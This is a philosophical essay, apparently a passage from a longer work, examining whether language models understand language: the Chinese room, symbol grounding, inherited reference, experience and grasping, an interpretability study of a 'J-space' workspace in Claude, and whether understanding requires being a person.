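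Searle accepts that some machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. He treats it as an empirical question whether some other material can produce understanding, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He denies only that running the right program is enough by itself to produce understanding.

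### Systems, robots and simulated brains

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only one part of the system that runs the program. The rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols are other parts, and the system as a whole may understand Chinese.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Searle adds that if we credited the system with understanding merely because it processes information, we would have to credit stomachs with understanding too.

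The answer about memorising rests on the doubtful inference that if one system contains another, the first can do whatever the second can. A program that imitates an old games console can run entirely inside a laptop, yet play games that the laptop's own operating system can't. Suppose we ask the man in Chinese what his favourite food is, and by following his memorised rules he produces the Chinese for "noodles". He prefers hamburgers, and he has no idea that anyone asked him about food. It would be natural to say that his head holds two stores of information with little connection between them.

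Searle considers a version of this and replies that the two aren't remotely alike. The English one includes the knowledge that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, and the Chinese one includes only the knowledge that certain squiggles follow others. That may be true, but we can't establish it by asking the man, since his ignorance is what we would expect either way. Nor do the good answers alone prove that the system understands. (The stomach is a weak comparison, because anyone who tried to converse with a stomach about hamburgers would have to make up both sides of the conversation.)

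In the robot reply, the computer controls a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that it can walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since they have added causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes.

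The concession matters little if we are asking whether AI systems can understand, rather than whether programs in the abstract can. The man's ignorance is no stronger an objection here than it was before, because no single cell in a person's visual system knows that there is a hamburger in front of her either. If a particular symbol arrives whenever a hamburger is in view, and the robot's arm then reaches for the hamburger, that symbol is connected to hamburgers in a way that the squiggles in the original room were not. This doesn't settle whether the connection is the right kind to give the symbol meaning.

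In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while she answers questions about a story. Searle replaces the computer with a man who looks up which valves to open in a system of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the answers come out of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he argues that simulating the firing of neurons likewise reproduces its pattern but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

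But a simulated calculation does give the right sum, so it matters whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic. There is also a well-known argument from gradual replacement, in which surgeons replace a Chinese speaker's neurons one at a time with devices that send the same signals at the same moments. She still talks about hamburgers exactly as before. If Searle is right, her words may at some point stop meaning anything to her, though nobody could tell from what she says or does. He could reply that the devices might have the brain's causal powers too, but then he needs to say which powers matter beyond sending the right signals, and he doesn't. This is probably the weakest part of his position, because without an answer we can't investigate what he calls an empirical question.

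### From a rule book to a trained network

People wrote the rules in Schank's program, but a language model learns its own representations. The journalist Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that this difference defeats the Chinese room argument. He asks us to plot animals on a graph by how deadly and how fast they are. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake closer to the scorpion than to the tiger. A language model places words in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings are usually close together. Searle's rule book contained no such map of meanings, so Wright thinks the claim that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics" was arguably true in 1980 but is false now.

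Searle's defenders can reply that his argument applies to language models too, since he said it did not depend on the details of Schank's programs. A language model multiplies and adds numbers, and a man with a list of its weights could do the same by hand without learning what the numbers have to do with snakes. The pair (8, 3) describes a rattlesnake only to someone who knows that the first number stands for deadliness. The training procedure is also a program, so the man could carry that out by hand as well.

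This defence is right but limited. Replacing the rule book with a network still strengthens the systems reply. It was hard to see what in the original room, apart from the man, could amount to understanding. A trained network may contain a structure that matches its subject and guides its answers, as the Othello network did, and the man would know nothing about it. The scale is also very different. If the network had a trillion weights and used each one once per token, a man doing one multiplication a second would need nearly 32,000 years to produce a single token. When we feel certain that nothing in the room understands, we are picturing a man with some sheets of paper, and it isn't clear that this feeling is a good guide to a process of that size.

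Wright hasn't refuted the argument, though he makes its already weak step from the man to the whole system look weaker. He leaves part of Searle's challenge unanswered, because a map that places words in relation to other words doesn't yet connect any of them to an animal.

### A dictionary and an octopus

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, describes someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. She looks up one string of symbols, finds another, looks that up, and never reaches anything she understands. If she already speaks another language, she might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. If Chinese is to be her first language, Harnad thinks it is impossible. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could have a meaning for the system that uses them that doesn't depend on people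 interpreting them, as the meaning of words in a book does.

His own solution starts from the senses. A system first needs something like a copy of the shapes that horses cast on the eye, so that it can compare them. It then has to learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" can then name whatever has those features. Some words must be linked to the world in this way, but others can be learned from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn from a sentence what a zebra is, and could then pick one out at first sight.

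The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the problem to language models. They define meaning as a relation between an expression, e, and something a speaker can use it to communicate, i, and they define understanding as working out i from e. A system trained only on text receives many examples of e and none of i, so they argue that it can't learn the relation.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar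 messages. A finds this meaningful, but only because she assumes that someone meant it. Later, when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

Bender and Koller make two claims with the octopus example. The first is that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This now looks less convincing, because the octopus had heard only two people chatting, while a modern language model has read survival guides and reports of bear attacks, and can usually give sensible advice about what to do in one. One could reply that today's models also learn from images and human ratings, so they no longer test the claim. The second claim is that no answer, however good, would show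 that the octopus knew what "bear" or "stick" meant. It couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Bender and Koller also require that a reply express an intention to communicate, which raises the separate question of whether only persons can have one.

Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that we can know about things without direct contact with them, because what we already know can serve as evidence for more. The texts in a training set are also far from random, since people have recorded centuries of observation in them. Much of our own knowledge does seem to be indirect. Historians know about Julius Caesar without having met him, but they have met other people and seen swords and rivers, and the octopus has no such starting point. The argument therefore works well against a demand for contact with each thing we talk about, but less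 well against Harnad's demand for contact with at least something.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

Perhaps words can be about things even if their user has no such starting point. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a logic student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which said that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. His message is a false claim about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it. So "Peano" in Luke's message refers to Peano, although the only substantial thing Luke believes about him is true of someone else. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks wouldn't refer to anybody.

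Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to the word's history, an idea from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On Kripke's view, as Cappelen and Dever explain it in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), someone first attaches a name to a thing, and later speakers pick the name up from one another in a chain that preserves what it refers to. We couldn't discover what "Paris" refers to by examining only the person who says it. Putnam adds that we often rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches.

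The text that a language model learns from has this kind of history too. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one sentence, a model trained on the same sentence might produce a word that refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They don't claim to have proved that the model's word refers, and they discuss two reasons for doubt. First, members may need to draw some of the usual inferences, for example that an elm is a tree, but language models are best at connections between words. Second, members may need to intend to use a word as others do. This can't require an explicit thought, since young children refer to things without one. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have even an implicit intention of this sort.

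The paper ends with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to correspond competently and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most of us would say his words refer to things. But perhaps we would say so because we know he is human, with needs and a point of view, and it is unclear whether we would say the same of something we knew only from its text.

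Even if a model's words refer, the model may understand them no better than a printed encyclopedia understands the name "Peano". Searle could accept that the symbols he passes out of the room refer to hamburgers, since Chinese speakers have long used them that way, and still say that he has no idea what they mean. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model refers. Inherited reference answers the complaint that a chatbot's words are connected to nothing, but a defender of machine understanding must still show that the model understands those words, for example by pointing to abilities and internal models that the encyclopedia lacks.

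### Degrees of grounding, and selection by training

Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, divides grounding into three kinds and says that a system can have more or less of each. Functional grounding comes from the role something has among other things. A bishop in chess, for example, is the piece that moves diagonally, and it doesn't refer to anything in the world. Social grounding comes from taking part in the ways people use language. Causal grounding comes from contact with things, either directly through perception and action or indirectly through texts by people who have had that contact. Lyre credits language models with a decent amount of functional grounding, a little social grounding (comparable to a young child's), and indirect causal grounding. He concludes that they have an elementary understanding of language.

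For the indirect kind, Lyre relies on evidence that models learn structures that match the world. In one study he cites, researchers could recover much of the structure of human colour perception from models that had processed only text. Such a structure might place orange between red and yellow. But a matching structure isn't enough to give words their meaning. If we swapped every colour for its opposite on a colour wheel, neighbouring colours would still be neighbours, and we couldn't tell from the pattern alone which point was red. Lyre also needs the causal history of the words to determine that.

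According to Lyre, a model's social grounding grows as people find the model more useful and include it in more of their conversations. A model could then become more grounded without changing at all. That is acceptable for reference, which can depend on what other people do, but harder to accept for understanding, because people don't come to understand more chemistry when others start to consult them about it.

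Some philosophers try to explain meaning by selection. Hearts were selected because they pump blood, so pumping is their function, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Likewise, a state of an animal's brain might represent danger because it helped the animal's ancestors avoid danger, which would make a false alarm a mistake. Training is also a form of selection, because it strengthens whatever reduces a model's error. But the first stage of training a language model selects for predicting text, so a state that becomes active in passages about summer might mean only that words like "warm" are likely to come next.

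Later stages of training may change this. Gomes and Shyam report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think training on human feedback lets current models overcome the grounding problem. This is plausible, because raters can reward an answer for being right about the world, not just likely. But raters reward what seems right to them, so training may equally select states that please them. Training on computer programs that have to run is a stronger case for grounding, because a program can fail even if every rater likes it.

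Suppose two networks have exactly the same weights, but one got them from training and the other by chance. The theory has the odd consequence that only the trained network's states would be about anything, even though both networks would give the same answers to every question. A doctor deciding whether to trust a network's diagnosis could ignore this difference, which suggests that selection explains something other than what she needs to know.

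### What cameras, robots and tools add

Many chatbots now accept photographs. Wright points out that you can aim your phone at an apple, ask what it is, and then ask which desserts you could make with it. Such a system can pick out the thing a word refers to, which the octopus couldn't do. If it does this reliably in bad light and with unfamiliar varieties, it has something close to the feature detectors Harnad asked for. Harnad warned that you can't simply plug a camera into a symbol system. The difficult part is learning to sort what comes through the camera, and image-recognition networks have to do this.

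Lyre illustrates the further steps with a character called Papageno, who grew up in a bare room. At first he has only books, newspapers, radio and a telephone, much like a text-only model. Then he gets pictures and perhaps video, any of which could be fake. Next he perceives the world directly but can't move, and finally he has a working body. Each step makes his grounding more direct. The body matters because it lets him check what he sees by acting, for example by picking up an apple.

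Tools are a less obvious source of grounding. Suppose a chatbot can run commands on a computer, and somebody asks it to delete a file. It sends the command, the file disappears, and a new listing confirms this. The chatbot has acted on the thing the word "file" refers to, without a camera or an arm. Words such as "folder", "web page" and "error message" may be better grounded in this system than "apple". A web search for "coconut" does much less to ground that word, because it mostly returns more text.

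None of this helps much with the argument about laws. A camera can show a courtroom or a book of statutes, but it can't show what makes a rule a law. People also learn that mainly from what others say and write. If the lack of a camera is a reason to doubt that a chatbot understands "coconut", it is a much weaker reason to doubt that it understands "law". Searle's man could also sit inside the robot, still matching shapes, and anyone convinced by the original argument will find this version just as convincing.

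The philosopher Christoph Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, doubts that sensors would make any fundamental difference. He distinguishes the context of an expression from its co-text, the text around it. "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, depending, for example, on the speaker's tone or what happened the day before. Language models calculate relations within co-text. Durt says adding sensors and motors would only give the model more co-text, because it would still be relating one set of data to another. By contrast, a child who learns the word "cat" from a single example already has a furry animal in her world and communicates with the adult who names it.

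The claim about sensors seems to apply equally to brains, which receive only nerve impulses and relate some of them to others. If a child's words can still be about cats, we need another reason to think a robot's can't. Durt's better reason is that the world matters to a child before she can speak, because she wants things and does things with other people. He may be right that nothing matters to a language model in this way. But then the model lacks a life in which cats matter, which theories of how symbols connect to things were never meant to provide. Durt also accepts that the surrounding text can make up for much of the missing context, because how people use words is closely tied to the situations in which they use them.

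### A conscious copyist

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough to make a language model's sentences mean something to the model itself. He imagines a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. She is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but the signs mean something only to an Egyptologist who reads them. A conscious language model might produce sentences in the same way. He thinks they would mean something to the model only if it had beliefs that could be correct or incorrect for it and was sensitive to errors and reasons.

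He also rejects the idea that models inherit meaning from human text. He argues that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense without detecting the difference. This shows that the training procedure doesn't require meaningful text, but the result could still differ when the text is meaningful. Similarly, a child who grew up hearing nonsense wouldn't show that other children learn nothing from conversation. On the Kripkean view, meaning depends on the history of the words, which differs between nonsense and meaningful text.

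It seems we could test sensitivity to errors and reasons by giving a chatbot a counterexample to see whether it withdraws its claim, and a bad objection to see whether it resists. Krzanowski would probably not consider a good result enough, because he thinks a model only optimises probabilities and is never committed to what it says. But if commitment consists neither in such abilities nor in consciousness, he needs to say what it is.

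The man in the Chinese room is conscious the whole time, which is a problem for anyone who says that the room lacks understanding because it lacks experience. He sees the symbols and may well be bored by them, so if an experience is missing, it must be the particular experience of understanding Chinese.

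## Whether understanding has to be experienced

An example from the philosopher Galen Strawson illustrates the experience that the man in the Chinese room lacks. Two people listen to the same French broadcast, and only one knows French. They hear much the same sounds, but the one who can follow the speaker has a very different experience. If understanding French consists of that difference, a system without experiences can't understand French, however well it translates.

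The example makes it plausible that understanding speech feels like something, and that the feeling isn't just the sound of the words. (This is disputable, because someone who knows French hears where one word ends and the next begins, so the sounds themselves may be different for her.) But the two listeners also differ in what they can do. If the broadcast is a flood warning, only the listener who knows French will know to move her car. Because she has both the experience and the ability, the example can't show whether her understanding consists of the experience or the experience merely comes with it. To show that, we would need a case in which someone has one without the other.

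### Bourget's theory of grasping

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, gives examples of people who believe something and can reason with it but don't grasp it. One is Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. She quits when a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer. She has learned nothing new about her own risk, but she now grasps what she only believed before.

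Another example is the philosopher Frank Jackson's invented character Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. She may believe that ripe tomatoes are red, but she seems to grasp it only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Knut Nordby, a real person who saw no colours, wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour couldn't help him understand "the true nature of colours".

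Bourget concludes that to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. Mary still grasps what red is when she's asleep, but only in the sense that she is disposed to have the right experience when she needs it. On this theory, a system that could never have experiences could not grasp anything. The main rival to Bourget's theory is what he calls the inferential theory, on which to grasp something is to have a thought that is suitably connected to one's other thoughts and intentions, so that one draws the right conclusions and acts on them. This is close to the ability account, and a machine might satisfy it.

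One of his objections is that nobody can specify which conclusions count. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many, so if grasp were the proportion of consequences someone could draw, everyone's grasp of everything would be zero. If we instead count what a perfect reasoner would infer, everyone fully grasps whatever they can think. But an ability theorist doesn't have to use either measure. We don't rate a chess player by the proportion of all possible positions she could win, and Hills's list and Woodward's what-if questions pick out a much smaller set of relevant conclusions. That set has vague boundaries, but the word "understand" is vague too.

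He also argues that the inferential theory makes Jane's story circular. If grasping the danger just is being ready to act on it, her grasp can't explain why she began to act. An ability theorist could answer that Jane acquired something more specific, perhaps a tendency to think of the danger whenever she reaches for a cigarette, and that this would explain why she quit. Or perhaps she was frightened. Bourget accepts that an emotion can change someone's behaviour directly, but stipulates that Jane's case isn't like that.

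Bourget's best argument concerns large numbers. The volume of the Sun is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. Bourget can calculate with this figure and infer that the Sun is larger than his house. Yet he doesn't think he really grasps how big it is, because nothing going through his mind would have been different if the numeral had stood for a number ten times larger. He thinks that with large numbers we mostly grasp the numerals and the rules for using them. For example, 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious, but the same fact in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is not, even to someone who knows both notations. If we grasped the numbers themselves, the fact should be equally obvious in both notations.

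This seems right about large numbers, but it makes the theory a weaker reason to deny that AI systems understand. Bourget says that in such cases we grasp "mere symbols and rules that allow us to emulate thinkers that grasp these facts". Searle says almost exactly the same about computers, but Bourget is describing people. Astronomers surely understand a great deal about the Sun, including why it is the size it is. So either understanding doesn't always require grasp in Bourget's sense, or people understand much less science than we suppose. The first seems more likely. Bourget could reply that an astronomer consciously grasps some simpler propositions and works out the rest from them. Perhaps she does, but he would still have to show that her understanding depends on the experience of grasping them, and not just on her ability to work out the rest.

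### The feeling of having understood

A common objection to theories like Bourget's is that people often feel they understand when they don't. The philosopher J. D. Trout and the psychologist Alison Gopnik have made this point. Keil's subjects, for example, thought they knew how helicopters work, a mistake he and Leonid Rozenblit call the illusion of explanatory depth.

Bourget answers that the objection confuses two experiences. On his theory, grasping that the rotor pushes air downwards is having an experience with that content. The general feeling of "now I get it" is a different experience, which can accompany almost any thought, including a mistaken one. Illusions of understanding show that this feeling is a poor sign of understanding, but not that understanding involves no experience.

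The reply answers the objection as it stands but leaves Bourget with a problem. Suppose someone vividly pictures a spinning rotor and is convinced that she grasps how a helicopter stays up, but can't say what would happen if the blades were flat. Bourget has to say she is experiencing some other, simpler content. She can't tell which content it is by looking inward, since Bourget himself says such experiences are fleeting and hard to describe. The natural way to find out is to see which questions she can answer. If her answers are only evidence of what she is experiencing, his theory survives, but we have no independent check on it. If they help determine what she is experiencing, abilities are part of grasping.

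### A proof, the Sun and grief

Experience could matter to understanding in three ways. It could be part of what understanding is, in which case nothing without experience understands. It could be necessary for acquiring understanding but not for keeping it. A system without experience might then still understand if somebody copied the right internal structure into it. Or experience could be only a sign by which people judge that they have understood, so a system could understand without it.

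Chen and colleagues suggest that even someone who thinks experience matters to understanding should probably give it the second role. Having been in love may be the only way to build an internal model of love, but even then, they say, the model would be the understanding, and the experience would only be how the person acquired it. The most plausible role for experience seems to depend on what one is trying to understand.

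Bourget describes someone who has checked every step of a proof and has it on good authority that the proof is correct, but can't see how the conclusion follows. She goes through it repeatedly until she sees it. Bourget says that she has then brought the relation between the premises and the conclusion into consciousness, without any large change in the inferences she can make. That is hard to believe, because we would expect her to be able to restore a missing line now, or to point to the step that uses a certain assumption. If she had the experience but could do nothing new, we would conclude that she only seemed to see it. We would still say she understood the proof if she could do all of this but reported no special experience. So in this case the experience looks like a sign of understanding, and a machine could understand the proof without it.

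The size of the Sun is a better example for Bourget. Its volume is about 1.3 million times the Earth's, and he found this easier to grasp after comparing a basketball with an apple seed. Chen and colleagues use a bowling ball and a peppercorn, and suggest that such a picture might even give a different kind of understanding, which beings without consciousness couldn't have. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney agrees with Bourget that grasping involves experience, but she thinks it also requires the mental act of matching what one experiences with what one is thinking about. That seems a sensible addition, because someone who looks at a ball and a peppercorn while thinking about something else learns nothing about the Sun.

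But the picture can also mislead. The Sun's diameter is about 109 times the Earth's, so its volume is about 1.3 million times as large. If a bowling ball about 216 millimetres across represents the Sun, the Earth should be about 2 millimetres across. If the peppercorn is 5 millimetres across, the ball has only (216/5)³, or about 80,000, times its volume. The comparison is then wrong by a factor of about sixteen in volume. Nothing in the experience of picturing it reveals the error, and we find it by calculating, which a machine can also do.

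Bourget could accept this, because he thinks people can grasp falsehoods and that they grasp a vaguer relation from such models than the exact one. But then someone with the picture consciously grasps something vague, while a machine without experience may have the exact ratio and be able to use it. The machine doesn't obviously understand the Sun's size less well, though it lacks the sense of how enormous the Sun is. A sense like that can change what people do, as when photographs of a few people in need move donors more than statistics about millions. Bourget takes this to show that the statistics don't fully enter our minds. It is also a reason not to rely on vividness, since a charity guided by its most moving photographs would probably help fewer people than one guided by the statistics.

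Grief is different because part of what we want to understand is an experience. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that truly understanding a grieving person requires imagining ourselves in their place, and so experiencing what grief is like. Much else about grief doesn't require this. A language model trained on memoirs and letters could predict that a widower will find the anniversary hard and may resent friends who avoid the subject, and so could a counsellor who has never lost anyone. But if the model has no experiences, it seems to lack a sense of what grief is like, which the counsellor can approach by imagining a loss of her own.

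Even here, experience may be necessary only for acquiring the understanding. A woman whose husband died ten years ago can understand a friend's grief without grieving now. Bourget would say that she is still disposed to have the right experience. But if a drug prevented her from having any such feelings for a day, we would probably say that she still understood what her friend was going through. If so, a perfect copy of whatever she has retained should understand it too, even if the copy had never felt anything. That is harder to accept, because it sounds odd to say that something knows what grief is like if it has never felt anything and never could. So the case for making experience part of understanding is strongest when the thing to be understood is an experience, and it doesn't apply to proofs.

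Chen and colleagues also mention the "artificial empathy paradox", in which sympathetic words lose their perceived value once people know an AI wrote them. The words are the same, so people evidently want more than good advice. They may want to hear from someone who knows what grief is like, or from someone who cares about them, and the paradox doesn't show which.

### A workspace inside a language model

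Whether any AI system has experiences is a further question, and we can't answer it by asking a chatbot. It learned to talk from people who constantly describe their experiences, so it would probably describe some too, whether or not it had any. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured which of a model's internal representations it is ready to put into words. They took the idea of a global workspace from a theory that most of the brain's processes run separately and without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can use. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

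The researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer of the network affects the activations at the last layer, at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The last layer determines how likely each token is to come next. J can therefore be used to find, for each token, a direction in which a push makes the model more inclined to produce that token, now or later. Suppose a push raises the score for "lemon" by 4 in a prompt about cocktails and by 0 in three other prompts. The average is only 1. A push that raises it by 3 in all four has an average of 3, so it is a better indication that the model is ready to say "lemon" whenever an occasion arises. The researchers call this tool the J-lens,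 and they call the patterns that combine a few of these directions the J-space.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was prominent in the J-lens. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 percent of the time. The researchers then split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space, which typically made up 6 or 7 percent of its variance, and everything else. When they adjusted both parts to the same strength, swapping the J-space part worked 59 percent of the time and swapping the rest worked 5 percent.

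The J-space also contained concepts that were absent from the model's output. When the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" appeared in the J-lens. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". An instruction to ignore a concept sometimes brought it into the J-space, though less often than an instruction to think about it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

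Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss another of the experiments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of replies Anthropic invited from outside researchers. The experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So it used one representation to answer questions about the language and something else to write in it. Anthropic's summary reports a similar split on a larger scale. With the J-space blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

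Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space serves many of the functions of a global workspace, though the model's architecture differs from the brain's. In the brain, signals circulate between regions, whereas in a language model they pass through the layers once for each token. The researchers "take no position" on how this relates to subjective experience. They rely on Block's 1995 distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Their experiments all concern access, and a model could have access to information without there being anything it is like to have it.

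Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, don't consider this a serious gap. They hold that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, and they suspect that people who insist on a further ingredient are hidden dualists. But they urge caution in comparing Claude with the human mind, since Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found by studying mechanisms inside language models, but they remain "highly uncertain" about phenomenal consciousness. They also doubt whether the J-space is one unified workspace, because a method that looks for directions with large effects on the output is likely to find influential representations even if they have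 little else in common.

A much more hostile reply, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness and argues that Anthropic benefits commercially when its models seem conscious. The commercial motive is a good reason to want independent checks, and Neel Nanda has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair if the J-space is treated as a measure of experience, since nobody knows what result would show that experience was absent. It is less fair to the claims about access, which could have turned out false. For example, exchanging "soccer" for "rugby" might have made no difference to the answer.

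Thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space* reports that when the researchers removed the contents of the J-space, the model's language about experience became flatter and more mechanical. Because the J-space consists, by construction, of what the model is ready to say, removing its contents should change how the model talks about experience whether or not the model has any.

Bourget's theory therefore doesn't by itself rule out machine understanding. If grasping is a kind of experience, and experience is just access, as Dehaene and Naccache say, then a language model with a workspace could grasp things, but if experience is more than access, the model might grasp nothing. More experiments on access won't decide between these views, because both are compatible with any result. Bourget also thinks that many of our conscious thoughts go unnoticed because the brain doesn't connect them to memory and speech.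 If he's right, the absence of something from the J-space wouldn't show that the model had no experience of it.

Researchers could still use the J-lens to study how a model deals with the argument about laws. Suppose "ambiguous" appeared in the J-space while the model was reading the second premise, before it had written anything, and the model accepted the argument when researchers removed that representation. They would have good evidence that the model had detected the fault and that its reply depended on detecting it, but they wouldn't know whether it had experienced anything in doing so.

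## Whether only persons can understand

Suppose researchers found that a chatbot's comment on the word "law" depended on detecting the word's ambiguity, and we also became convinced that detecting it felt like something to the chatbot. Some philosophers would still deny that the chatbot understood the argument. In their view, understanding belongs to a whole person, or at least to a living creature, and a network is neither. The definitions of understanding don't establish this, so these philosophers need a separate argument for it.

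### How we use the word

In section 281 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that we can call something conscious, or say that it sees or hears, only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. He meant this as a point about language rather than biology. We learn a word like "pain" in connection with crying, limping and holding a sore knee, and he thought it loses its sense when we apply it to something that does nothing of the kind. It is hard to make sense of a stone being in pain, but the word seems to fit as soon as we look at a wriggling fly. Section 281 doesn't mention understanding, though Wittgenstein later says much the same about thinking.

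Anthony Kenny used this idea in 1971 to criticise what he called the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining how a person sees by supposing that something inside her head does the seeing. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker extended the criticism in 2003. They hold that a woman understands chemistry but her brain doesn't, much as an aeroplane flies but its engine doesn't. This criticism may be fair when applied to brains, but a chatbot isn't part of a person. At most, it is a reason to ask whether the whole system that answers the user understands, rather than whether its weights do.

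The claim about use does bear on machines, but people now say every day that a chatbot understood or misunderstood their question. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* raises the same difficulty with a much simpler machine. Most of us deny that calculators think, yet we say that they add and subtract, and calculating is a mental ability. Hacker's side can reply that such talk only extends the ordinary use, as when we say that a car refuses to start. That is surely right about cars, but anyone who says the same about chatbots needs a reason other than how people talk, because people credit machines with some mental abilities while denying that they think.

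The obvious reason to deny that a chatbot understands is that it doesn't behave enough like a living human being. It doesn't eat, sleep or flinch. For pain this seems decisive, because flinching is a large part of how people show pain. People show that they understand an argument in other ways, such as restating it, objecting to a premise or finding a better argument, and in these respects a chatbot resembles an adult more closely than a fly or a baby does. Wittgenstein doesn't specify in his remark which resemblances count. If they are the ones relevant to the word in question, his standard leaves much more room for machine understanding than it first appears to.

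Other writers emphasise being alive. The education researcher Stephen Downes summarises, and rejects, Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann's view that language is tied to embodiment, participation and precariousness. A living thing is precarious because it must keep itself going and may fail. The philosopher Cheryl Chen similarly told the Harvard Gazette that when someone says "It's raining", we assume she has felt rain on her skin and perhaps been annoyed at forgetting her umbrella. This is persuasive for rain and hunger, but a living body seems to help as little as a camera does with the argument about laws.

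### Being answerable

Wilfrid Sellars held that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her among those who can justify what they say, as well as describing her state. Robert Brandom illustrates the idea with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot identifies red things as reliably as we do, but it doesn't understand what it says, because it can't infer that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green.

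Brandom treats an assertion as a move in a game where the players keep score. Someone who says "nature obeys laws" commits herself to whatever follows from it, and others may ask what entitles her to say it. If they show that she has changed the meaning of "law", she has to withdraw her conclusion or repair the argument. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models and concludes that algorithms only produce possible moves and that people decide what standing those moves have. On this view, keeping score requires taking part in a practice of holding each other to account.

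A chatbot does better than the parrot, since it can draw the inferences. It can also keep score in one sense, by pointing out that a user's latest claim contradicts something she said ten minutes ago. Brandom would want more. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that he refuses to explain norms by dispositions, because this would leave no room for the difference between what people do and what is correct. A model that had only learned what people usually write would lack that distinction. But a chatbot can explain why a popular argument is bad, so it hasn't simply learned to agree with the majority.

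The more important difference is that we can't hold a chatbot to account in the ordinary way. If it misleads us, it may apologise, but it has no reputation to lose, and in a new conversation it may have no record of what it said. A woman with severe amnesia is in a similar position, since by tomorrow she will have forgotten any promise or claim she makes today, and it would be pointless to reproach her for it. But she could still follow the argument about laws this afternoon and find the fault in it. Being sensitive to reasons is plausibly part of understanding an argument, since arguments consist of reasons, but the social status of being accountable for what one says seems to be a separate matter.

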